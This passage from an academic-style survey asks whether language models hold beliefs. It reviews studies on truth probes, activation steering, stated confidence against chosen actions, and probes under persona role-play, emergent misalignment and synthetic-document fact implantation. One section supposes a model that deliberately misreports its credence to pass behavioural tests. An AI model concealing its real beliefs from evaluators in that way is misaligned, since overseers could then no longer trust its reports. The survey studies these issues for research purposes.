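| Cities | logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
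| "Larger" and "smaller" | difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two rows show why we need separate tests for whether information can be read from a model and whether the model relies on it. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. But in the 13B model, pushing along the logistic direction had little effect, while pushing along the difference of averages almost reversed the verdicts. One possible reason is that logistic training tilts the direction away from other features that would interfere with its classifications. This helps it separate the sentences but may point it away from the direction the model relies on.

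The intervention with the cities direction shows that the model's verdicts on Spanish words depend on the altered activations, and that a direction learned from an unrelated subject can control those verdicts. This is much stronger evidence than a high AUROC. The result would be hard to explain if the probe had found something specific to sentences about cities.

The last row of the table shows that an intervention can change a model's verdict using a direction that doesn't identify truth. The researchers found this direction using nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. It was a poor guide to truth, doing worse than chance on some sets of sentences. Yet in the 13B model it switched verdicts from "false" to "true" almost as well as the cities direction did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are strongly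 correlated for the Spanish sentences (*r* = 0.95), but they list the result among the questions they couldn't answer.

The direction could also control whether the model outputs "TRUE", rather than represent truth. The labelled examples showed that a label would follow, so the model might have been preparing one by the end of the statement. We could check this by swapping the labels in the examples, so that the model learns to write "FALSE" after true statements. If the direction represents truth, increasing it should then make "FALSE" more likely, but if it controls the output "TRUE", increasing it would still produce "TRUE". As with the truthful and deceptive advisers, only the goal would differ between the two cases, but here the experimenter would set it.

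The result also does not show that the model relies on the same state when nobody asks for a verdict, as it would have to when recommending an umbrella. Ying and colleagues got small effects when they steered a model's answers to factual questions, which is some reason to doubt that it does, although they used a different model and different directions.

A failed intervention is also ambiguous. If a model stores the same verdict in two places and either is enough to produce the output, changing only one will have no effect, even though the model relies on the information.

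### Sixteen replies from one number

For the assistant persona, the version of the standard for speakers requires the credence to predict what else the assistant says and does. Smolin and Wilder, who published their study in September 2026, test this for three kinds of uncertain claim:

- a patient, described by data from a US health survey, has chronic kidney disease;
- a particular player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf;
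- people in one condition of a social-science experiment scored higher on average than people in the other.

There were 500 cases of each kind, and each case had 16 prompts. Three asked for judgements of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions. One of these was an ordinary decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four thresholds in three ways. For example, a 20% threshold could be presented as an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, a bet that wins four points or loses one, or a statement that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who cares only about the average result should switch from no to yes at 20% in all three.

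Let *z* be the model's hidden credence in a case. The equation for a yes-or-no decision *j* is

logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). The ratio of the two constants fixes the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β*ⱼ* fixes how sharply it switches. The table shows two invented models that both switch at 20%.

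| Credence *z* | Chance of yes, β = 2 | Chance of yes, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

In the equation for stated probabilities, reports scatter randomly around an average of *z*. This puts *z* on the same scale as an ordinary probability.

The test is informative only if the equations are this simple. A single number can store any amount of information in its digits, so with complicated enough equations, *z* could encode all 16 replies separately. Requiring "yes" to become more likely as credence rises rules this out. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

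They estimated the constants from one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three judgements of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the judgements. They measured the accuracy of these predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to replies other than yes or no. Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models much lower.

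In a harder test, the researchers used the method to predict kinds of decision that they hadn't used to estimate the constants. They estimated the constants from two of the three ways of presenting a threshold and tested the third, did the same with the three subjects, or held out both a presentation and a subject at once. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1. This is hard to explain if a model has separate habits for bets about werewolves and rules about kidney screening. It suggests that the replies have a common structure, as we would expect if the model used one credence in all of them.

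The finding that one stated probability gives over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models is also based on concordance. Smolin and Wilder calculated the concordance from that one reply and from all the replies except the one they were predicting. They subtracted 0.5 from each, since guessing would score 0.5, and divided the first result by the second. For example, concordances of 0.87 and 0.90 would give 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%.

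This is the best evidence that the assistant's stated credence meets the version of the use standard for speakers. But predicting a decision from a credence doesn't show that the credence caused it. Suppose a model gives older patients with high blood pressure a high probability of disease and recommends screening them, but neither reply depends on an estimate of risk. The probability would still predict the recommendation, because both depend on age and blood pressure. Success with unfamiliar betting odds makes this kind of explanation less plausible, since the model has to adjust to the odds somehow.

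The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model may have written down a probability estimate and compared it with the threshold. If so, it did use a credence, but one it produced anew for each question.

### Credences formed while reasoning

The idea that models form credences as they reason fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that about half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case depended on the reasoning it wrote beforehand. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases of each kind. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and stated a probability five times after each one.

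In a second experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Probabilities generally predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. This is closer to an intervention than the main study, because the facts stay fixed while the reasoning changes. The stated probabilities and decisions tend to change together. However, a piece of reasoning contains much besides a credence, including arguments for particular choices, so the experiment can't show which part of the text caused the changes.

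Predictions from different reasoning were usually still better than chance. So the assistant seems to start with some opinion about the patient and form the rest as it writes. If so, its credence before reasoning would only partly predict what it eventually does.

How much the reasoning matters seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from activations partway through their reasoning. On the mostly factual questions of MMLU, the probes could often identify the answer almost immediately, long before the written reasoning showed any sign of it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text tended to reveal the answer at about the same time, especially in DeepSeek-R1.

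A successful probe shows only that the answer can be read from a model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues also interrupted the models' reasoning and asked them to answer at once. On MMLU, these early answers usually matched the ones the models gave after reasoning in full, so the models could already use the information and didn't need much of the later text. For an easy question, an internal state near the start of the reasoning may be a better candidate for the belief that guides the answer than anything the model writes afterwards.

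### Stated confidence and action

Other researchers have found that models' actions don't match the confidence they state. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe their test as putting Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion into practice. They assume only that the value of each action depends on the patient's true state and that the model tends, perhaps with some randomness, to choose actions it expects to be better, so they don't need to know what the model wants.

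A stated credence must then meet two conditions. The first is sufficiency, which means that the number must reflect everything the model knows about the patient's illness that affects its decision. In an invented example, a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 50 of them and clears the other 50. Of those it diagnoses, 20 are ill, compared with 10 of those it clears. The model gave both groups the same number but diagnosed the group with more illness, so it was acting on information that it left out of the number.

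The second condition is that as the stated credence rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Both conditions are necessary. A model that stated random numbers and acted at random would meet only the first condition, since its actions would contain no information about illness.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. The models stated a probability in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no decision. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. In nine, the choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Six more were compatible with this requirement, and only Llama on patients with fever clearly violated it.

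The failures of sufficiency were often small. Adding the model's chosen action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Some reductions were larger, including 22% for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease. So a strong model's stated probability is usually a good summary of what it acts on, though how good depends on the subject.

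This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. Their hidden number is based on many replies, so it can include information that a single stated probability omits. When they used that number to test a version of the sufficiency condition, they found only small violations for highly capable models.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion, that the confidence models express about static questions doesn't align with their behaviour in interactive settings. One of its tests, as Yamin and colleagues describe it, was whether models bet in the direction of their beliefs. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also reports that stated belief and chosen action can disagree in a game with hidden information.

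How serious a mismatch is depends on its form. Suppose a model states a 60% chance that a patient is ill but refuses a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. To maximize expected points, it should accept whenever its credence is above a third. But if it reliably accepts such bets when its stated credence is above 70% and refuses them when it is below, its credence still guides its choice, and it may be cautious about betting. Smolin and Wilder found shifted thresholds like this in weaker models. A model that gives an event a 70% chance and then bets against it at even odds is much harder to interpret this way, unless it does so systematically.

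The most damaging results are those in which actions don't respond to confidence at all. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, someone who is 60% confident can expect to lose 3.4 points by answering, so they should decline. A model that answers regardless of its confidence isn't using its stated credence to decide whether to answer. It might still use that credence for other things, such as choosing how cautiously to word the answer.

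In other tests, stated confidence predicts action well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, so in those tests it did better on use than on accuracy. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with imaginary money, about 99% of answers were right when models bet at least 40,000 coins, while answers with tiny bets were much less reliable.

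An apparent mismatch between a model's stated beliefs and its actions can also be good strategy. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between the beliefs that models stated and those inferred from their actions, but 35% of the batches of experiments they chose included none of the options they rated highest. A scientist may sensibly try a less promising option to learn more about it, so those choices don't necessarily show that the models failed to use their stated beliefs.

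The results vary too much to support a general conclusion about the assistant. In single decisions with clearly stated stakes, the strongest models' credences predict what they do. Longer interactions are harder because a model has to recognize for itself that its confidence matters, and there is less reason to assume that its credences will predict its actions there.

### Whether prediction is enough

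For interpretationists, who hold that behaviour determines what a system believes, Smolin and Wilder's results are close to all the evidence one could want. Wilder takes a similar approach in a blog post on the psychology of language models, asking whether attributing a belief lets us infer what a model will do next. He adds that predictability isn't enough, since we can predict a clock perfectly without attributing beliefs to it. The predictions have to come from treating the system as at least roughly rational, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour.

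The main argument for this view is that we attribute beliefs to people without examining their brains. If neuroscientists found no separate state for someone's belief that the shop is open, we would still expect her to walk there. An interpretationist can therefore accept everything Marks and Tegmark found and treat it as information about *how* a model has beliefs, not whether it has them.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for an internal representation because they want to use belief attributions for purposes for which predicting behavior may not be enough. In their hiring example, a company needs to know whether a model rejected an applicant for the reason the model gave. Someone who wants to correct a mistaken belief by changing the model also has to know which internal state to change.

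Deception is the clearest case. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.10 in the knuckle claim, but has a motive to appear less sure and acts as if it were 0.15 in every test. Its replies would be coherent, and a hidden number of 0.15 would predict them. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a model sophisticated enough could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. The interpretationist can answer that the model would act on 0.10 in some other situation, so a complete record of its dispositions would expose the pretence. This is a good answer about what belief is, but nobody has such a record, and we may not be able to safely create the situations that matter most.

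The disagreement is deeper for a system whose behaviour would look right in *every* situation but which has no internal state that functions as a belief. An example is an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. An interpretationist who cares only about behaviour would have to say that the table has beliefs. The table would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, because changing one entry affects only one reply, and no single state guides its replies about bets, screening and probabilities. No real model is such a table, but a model might resemble one on some subjects.

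An experiment could combine the two approaches. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a precise description of behaviour gives researchers something definite to explain inside the model. A researcher could look for a direction in the activations that tracks *z*, then push a patient's representation along it until the stated probability of kidney disease rose from 15% to 30%. If the model acted reliably on this credence, its replies should change for questions with a threshold of 20%, whether they mention a rule, a bet or the consequences of an error, and stay the same at 5%, 10% and 33%. A push that only made the model more inclined to say yes would probably change some of the replies at 33% too.

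## Whether a probe reads the model or the character it plays

A researcher could raise the probability of kidney disease inside a model, and see all the right replies change, without learning whose credence had risen. The model might now take the disease to be more likely, or it might only have a new prediction about what the doctor it is playing would say. The number a probe gives a sentence is ambiguous in the same way, because it could track any of these:

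- what the model takes to be true, whoever is speaking;
- what the current speaker would affirm;
- what is likely to be written at this point in the text.

A probe that tracks what the speaker would affirm is another way of measuring the persona's opinion, and one that tracks likely text is close to measuring the raw mixture. Only a probe that tracks what the model takes to be true gives a separate candidate for the model's beliefs.

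Role-play can help show whether a probe reads the model or the character it plays. For example, a researcher could tell a model that it is Aristotle, who thought that the Sun moved around the Earth, and compare the probe's readings before and after.

| Sentence | If the probe tracks the model's view | If it tracks the speaker | If it tracks likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Sun moves around the Earth" | stays low | rises | rises |
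| "The Earth moves around the Sun" | stays high | falls | falls |
| "Athens is not in Egypt" | stays high | stays high | stays low |

The sentence about Athens is useful because Aristotle would agree with it but hardly anyone would write it.

### Alice's opinions and Bob's mistakes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave early evidence that probes can pick up a character's opinion in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They studied contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, and proved that a probe can get a perfect score on the method's measure by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant. Scoring well on that measure therefore doesn't explain why a probe would find truth. They argue that in practice the method finds whatever is most prominent in the activations.

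One test of this used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that is now very old. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, many of the probes learned to tell those two words apart and ignored whether the review was positive. When the prompt instead included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and did badly at predicting whether the review was positive.

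Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion. That doesn't easily explain the results of another experiment, in which Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the last text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer she would be expected to give, even though she hadn't yet said anything about that text. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

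Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. Evidently they also contained something close to Alice's view, and nothing in the unsupervised method favoured the right answers over it.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on labels would reproduce a character's mistakes. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. When checking sums, for instance, Bob accepted a result only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matches the right answer, and then used them on Bob's prompts, where the two often differ. In the middle layers, the probes usually still tracked the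 right answer.

To measure this, Mallen and colleagues compared each probe with a floor (a probe trained to predict Bob's answers) and a ceiling (a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts). The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between the floor and the ceiling, and 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In that harder test, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

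A model has to work out the right sum to produce Bob's wrong one, so it isn't surprising that a probe could find the right sum. But some of Bob's mistakes didn't require knowing the answer. When asked whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, Bob only checked the second sentence for words such as "not". The best probe still recovered 86% of the gap on the hard questions of this kind.

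This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while writing something else. It is weaker evidence about role-play, because Bob is hardly a character. He is a name that triggers a rule, with no era, profession or worldview.

### How earlier text changes a reading

A probe's reading can change with the context for reasons other than who is speaking. Someone who hears that a picture shows four children playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to such premises and ignore irrelevant ones. They recorded a probe's reading for a sentence by itself, after a relevant premise, after an unrelated premise and after a string of random characters.

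Each error was measured as a share of the relevant premise's effect. In an invented example, if the premise raises the probability that the children are wet from 0.50 to 0.80 and an unrelated sentence raises it from 0.50 to 0.56, the error is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2. The probes generally responded to context, but text that should have made no difference often changed their outputs too. The kinds of error depended on the layer, the model and the type of data.

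Schouten and colleagues also moved a premise's activations along the truth direction and checked whether the probe's reading for the later sentence changed. Their results suggest that it did, and that the models use the direction when they draw inferences from the text. This is some evidence of use in a task where nobody asks about the premise, although the models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters.

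A long conversation can completely reverse a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. At first, telling the model it was "opposite day" and showing it two inverted answers was enough to flip the probe's classifications. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe could no longer succeed by detecting which answer the prompt called for.

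They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The improved probe still classified answers to basic science questions much as before, but its classifications reversed on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The same thing happened with a conversation about chakras in which the chatbot ends up describing itself as a god. When the researchers used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's classifications switched back and forth depending on which side the model was voicing.

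We would expect this switching if the probe tracks the speaker, and Lampinen and colleagues also prefer role-play to a change of belief as the explanation. But "Do you experience qualia?" is about whoever "you" refers to, so if the speaker is a conscious character, "yes" may be correct within the fiction. It is less clear that this could explain the reversal on questions about chakras, where the model's correct answers fell from 78% to zero.

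A prompt can also change a belief without giving the model a role to play. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They also gave it more theatrical roles, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, but it nearly always returned to its usual identity once told it could stop role-playing. Models rated the Qwen prompt as much more plausible than these roles. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which counts against the idea that it was only obeying the prompt.

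Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt may really have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a probe's reading should change with that prompt. Having a model play a historical figure such as Aristotle is a better test of whether a probe reads the character rather than the model, since the model has overwhelming evidence that it isn't Aristotle.

### Fifteen personas from the past

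In their June 2026 study of role-play, Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they generated 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on matching topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that the luminiferous aether transmits light. Since all the statements are false, a probe that tracks only the model's own view should score both sets alike.

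They gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas in several ways. The lightest methods were a detailed prompt and a set of up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life that never named them. For persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. For character training, they described the persona's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description over its usual ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

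They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model malicious more generally. Here the examples were bad medical advice, and the trained model gave misaligned answers to 6% of unrelated open-ended questions.

Probe scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The researchers also made the model assert each false claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

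| Method | Move towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three probe figures measure somewhat different things. The +0.05 is how much the probe's score rose for falsehoods believed in the persona's era. The +0.124 is how much more it rose for those than for falsehoods the persona would have rejected. The +0.28 comes from a deeper layer and concerns different claims, which deny atrocities or praise the people who committed them.

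Some fairer comparisons give the same order. At that deeper layer, era-believed falsehoods rose by 0.20 relative to the other falsehoods after character training, but fell by 0.03 after persona fine-tuning. In another test, Llama was fine-tuned with the same settings on about 7,000 examples of either Ada Lovelace's answers or bad medical advice. The relevant falsehoods rose by 0.17 with Lovelace's answers and 0.44 with the medical advice.

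Prompting, like persona fine-tuning, had little effect on which statements the probe classified as true, even though the model claimed the persona's identity every time the researchers asked. The probe's log-odds scores fell by 2.38 for simple truths, 1.88 for falsehoods the persona would have rejected, and 0.91 for falsehoods the persona would have believed. The general fall may come from the chat format, which shifts all the scores, so the differences between the kinds of statement are more informative. The odds of "true" for falsehoods the persona would have believed rose by a factor of about 2.6 relative to the other falsehoods.

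That is a real shift toward the speaker's view. But a probe that tracked only the speaker would rate falsehoods the era believed as true and modern discoveries as false, as in the example of Aristotle and the Earth's motion. Sturgeon and colleagues found that neither prompting nor persona fine-tuning significantly lowered the probe's scores for truths that the persona's era rejected, compared with truths the persona would have accepted. Character training did lower them, and the character-trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

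The results also count against the idea that the probe only tracks likely text. People must have written that light travels through an aether far more often than they wrote claims nobody believed. Yet without a persona, the probe gave falsehoods people once believed a slightly lower average score than those nobody believed (−1.10 against −0.97). This isn't decisive, because modern authors often mention the aether to say that it doesn't exist.

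The model's information about what the persona would endorse seems to lie mostly outside the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate falsehoods the persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. This probe was right 95% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. It may have learned to recognize outdated science more than a particular person's opinions, but either way it measured something different from the truth probe.

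These findings seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. The placement of the statements doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether they put each statement in the user's message or in the model's own turn. A better explanation may be how obvious the pretence was. Playing Darwin is plainly a performance, whereas a conversation that drifts into claims of consciousness isn't labelled as fiction. This would also explain why science-fiction stories changed the readings in Gemma much less than the conversations did. Researchers could test this by putting the same false claims into an open role-play and a gradual conversation, using the same model and probe for both.

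### Controls and retrained probes

To test whether any long prompt would make old beliefs look truer, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the 32 biographical facts with a mix of facts about the other personas, or with encyclopedia-style facts. On Llama, the log odds of falsehoods believed in the persona's era rose relative to other falsehoods by 0.88 with the right biography, 0.67 with the mixed biographies, and about 0.33 with the encyclopedia facts. So most of this effect doesn't depend on the particular person. Facts about Thucydides and Ada Lovelace may be enough to suggest that the speaker belongs to the past. On Qwen 3 8B, only the right biography had a positive effect.

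Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction itself, so a probe trained on the original model might miss a real change or show one that didn't happen. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model, using the same simple true and false statements. At the deeper layer, the new direction was about 35 degrees from the old one after persona fine-tuning, 55 degrees after emergent misalignment and 66 degrees after character training. Character training rotated the direction most but changed the scores less than emergent misalignment did, so the angle is a poor guide to how far a model's view of the world has changed.

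A retrained probe could also mislead, for example by learning to recognize old-fashioned topics. For character training, the original probe showed a gap of only 0.04 at the deeper layer, compared with 0.20 for the retrained one. To find out which to trust, the researchers kept the original probe's direction but reset its scale using the new model's scores for simple truths and falsehoods. The gap grew to 0.39 and was positive for all 15 personas, which suggests that the original probe's scale was wrong, not its direction. They also removed from the activations the direction that separates era-believed falsehoods from the others, and 61% of the retrained probe's gap remained.

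The evidence for emergent misalignment is more straightforward. Claims denying atrocities moved towards "true" by 0.29 on the retrained probe and by 0.48 on the original one, so retraining the probe didn't create the change. The fall in scores for modern truths after character training is less secure because it didn't show up on the original probe.

### Why the probe and the challenge disagree

Emergent misalignment ranks well ahead of character training on the probe but slightly behind it on the challenge test. One reason is that the figures cover different claims: the probe's +0.28 is for claims about atrocities, whereas the 56% is an average over 13 subjects, including ordinary facts. The misaligned model often defended false claims about ordinary facts too, although their probe scores had risen by only 0.01. So the challenge test partly measures a general unwillingness to back down.

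That can't be the whole explanation, since the misaligned model defended only 35% of *true* statements. But it does make the defence rate a poor measure of how true a claim seems to the model.

Character training may also teach a model to defend claims without changing how it represents them. It rewards answers that fit the persona over the model's usual ones, and a convincing portrayal of Darwin would defend his opinions. After persona fine-tuning, by contrast, the model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the persona.

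We shouldn't read too much into the reversal, because the gap between 62.3% and 56% is small compared with the variation among personas, whose defence rates had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Emergent misalignment ranks ahead on the test of whether the model reasons from a claim, as it does on the probe.

The two kinds of evidence also agree somewhat about individual statements. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), but the relationship held for 14 of the 15 personas. This is some evidence that the probe measures something relevant to behaviour, but it doesn't show that what the probe measures causes the behaviour.

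### Facts implanted by documents and by prompts

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the challenge test from Slocum and colleagues, whose models usually kept relying on falsehoods learned from synthetic documents, such as the wrong baking temperature for cakes. That is a much deeper change than persona fine-tuning produced. The reason may be that persona fine-tuning teaches a model what one man says, whereas the documents present a claim as something many writers agree on.

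When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate the documents, it judged those on most subjects to be highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. After training on them, it still treated their claims as true. So the model could recognize a suspicious source when asked, but didn't discount the source's claims while learning from them.

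Claims in a prompt are easier to dislodge than claims trained into the model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to treat whatever appears in a marked part of the prompt as true. For each claim, the researchers trained the model on 200 to 500 documents that assumed the claim, with the claim stated in the marked part. This worked better than putting a claim in an ordinary model's prompt, but the model gave up the resulting beliefs when challenged over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim resisted such challenges better.

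These results suggest that models keep claims made in a particular context somewhat separate from what they treat as true in general. The results don't show that a probe reads the model's view, since training on documents also changes which text the model predicts.

### Tracking the source of a text

In September 2026, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, reported that models keep track of the hidden state of whatever is producing a text. They used artificial sources that write strings of two or three letters. Each source is always in one of a few hidden states, which determines how likely each letter is, and it can change state as it writes. The best possible predictor assigns a probability to each state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every letter, and calculates the chance of the next letter *k* as

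p(*k*) = Σ η*ᵢ**M*ᵢ(*k*),

where ηᵢ is the probability of state *i* and *M*ᵢ(*k*) is the chance that state *i* produces *k*. This has the same form as the raw mixture, with states in place of speakers.

The state probabilities can contain more information than the prediction. Suppose one speaker always writes F, another always writes Q, and a third picks one of the two letters at random each time. A reader who gives the first two speakers a probability of 0.5 each will also give F a probability of 0.5, and so will a reader who is sure the speaker is the third. But after seeing an F, the first reader is certain that the next letter will be F, while the second still gives F a probability of 0.5.

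The researchers gave six open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, strings of 20,000 letters from 40 such sources. Linear probes recovered the state probabilities from the activations, with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and source. Where the state probabilities contained more information than the next-letter prediction, the activations did too. The researchers then altered the part of the activations that the probes had identified. The models still predicted well when the altered activations matched the correct state probabilities, but much worse when the activations matched unrelated ones. This suggests that the models use these probabilities to predict the next letter.

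These sources are very different from human writers. Each source had only a few states, and the researchers chose sources the models could predict well and looked at the activations only after at least 15,000 letters. Human writers are far more numerous, and we don't have a list of exact probabilities for them. Balcells and colleagues show that models can represent weights over hidden states, but it is still a guess that they represent weights over people like the specialist and the wellness writer in the knuckle example.

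If they do, the raw mixture and the internal probe are less separate than they seem, because the mixture's weights would be in the activations, where a researcher could read and change them. A probe trained to detect truth might be reading those weights by accident. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a reliable writer, who picks the true sentence from a true-false pair 95% of the time, or a careless one, who picks at random. After a true sentence, the reliable writer's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.66, and after a false one it falls to 0.09. A probe that read only this weight would separate the two sentences perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues cite a related proposal, that truth directions emerge because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements.

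To test this, a researcher could put "Paris is in France" in a flat-earth pamphlet and "Paris is in Italy" in an otherwise careful encyclopedia. If the probe reads the writer's reliability, the pamphlet should lower the score for the true sentence and the encyclopedia should raise the score for the false one. The probe would still depend on some information about Paris, because the model can't adjust the weights correctly without information about which sentence a reliable writer would choose.

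## Whether one candidate can meet all four standards at once

Even a probe that read the model's own view, whichever character was speaking, would have to be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would have to use the state the probe read. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results) and on single attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism).

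Large models distinguished true statements from false ones well, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state's role makes it a belief.

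This is the most direct support so far for the internal probe as a candidate. But the four results show a single belief-like state only if they all concern the same state. Suppose a researcher tests ten attention heads and finds that seven meet each standard, though not necessarily the same seven. Three heads then fail each standard, which makes twelve failures in all, so every head could fail at least one.

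The same problem can arise within a single head or layer. A probe trained on many subjects has a different direction from one trained on cities alone. If the cities probe steered best and the probe trained on many subjects transferred best, those results would come from two different candidates. To show that one candidate met all four standards, a researcher would have to choose one direction in one place before testing and report all four results for it.

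Reliable steering is also not enough to meet the use standard, because even a direction that tracks truth poorly could switch a model's verdicts.

### The best reading and the strongest push

The direction that best separates true statements from false ones may not be the best one to push activations along to change the model's answers. Suppose, for illustration, that activations have two independent features. The first averages 3 higher for true statements than for false ones, with a variance of 9 among statements with the same truth value. The second averages only 1 higher, but its variance is 0.25. A good probe relies mostly on the second feature because it is less noisy. If the model's answers depend on the first, pushing along the probe's direction will have little effect on them.

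Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these extremes. For independent features, their formula gives feature *i* a weight proportional to

Δ*ᵢ* / (σ*ᵢ*² + λ),

where Δ*ᵢ* is the difference between the averages for true and false statements, and σ*ᵢ*² is the variance among statements with the same truth value. With λ = 0, noisy features get little weight. As λ grows, the direction approaches the simple difference of averages. The table applies the formula to the two invented features, with directions of length 1 and normally distributed variation.

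| λ | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 4.6 (the average variance) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
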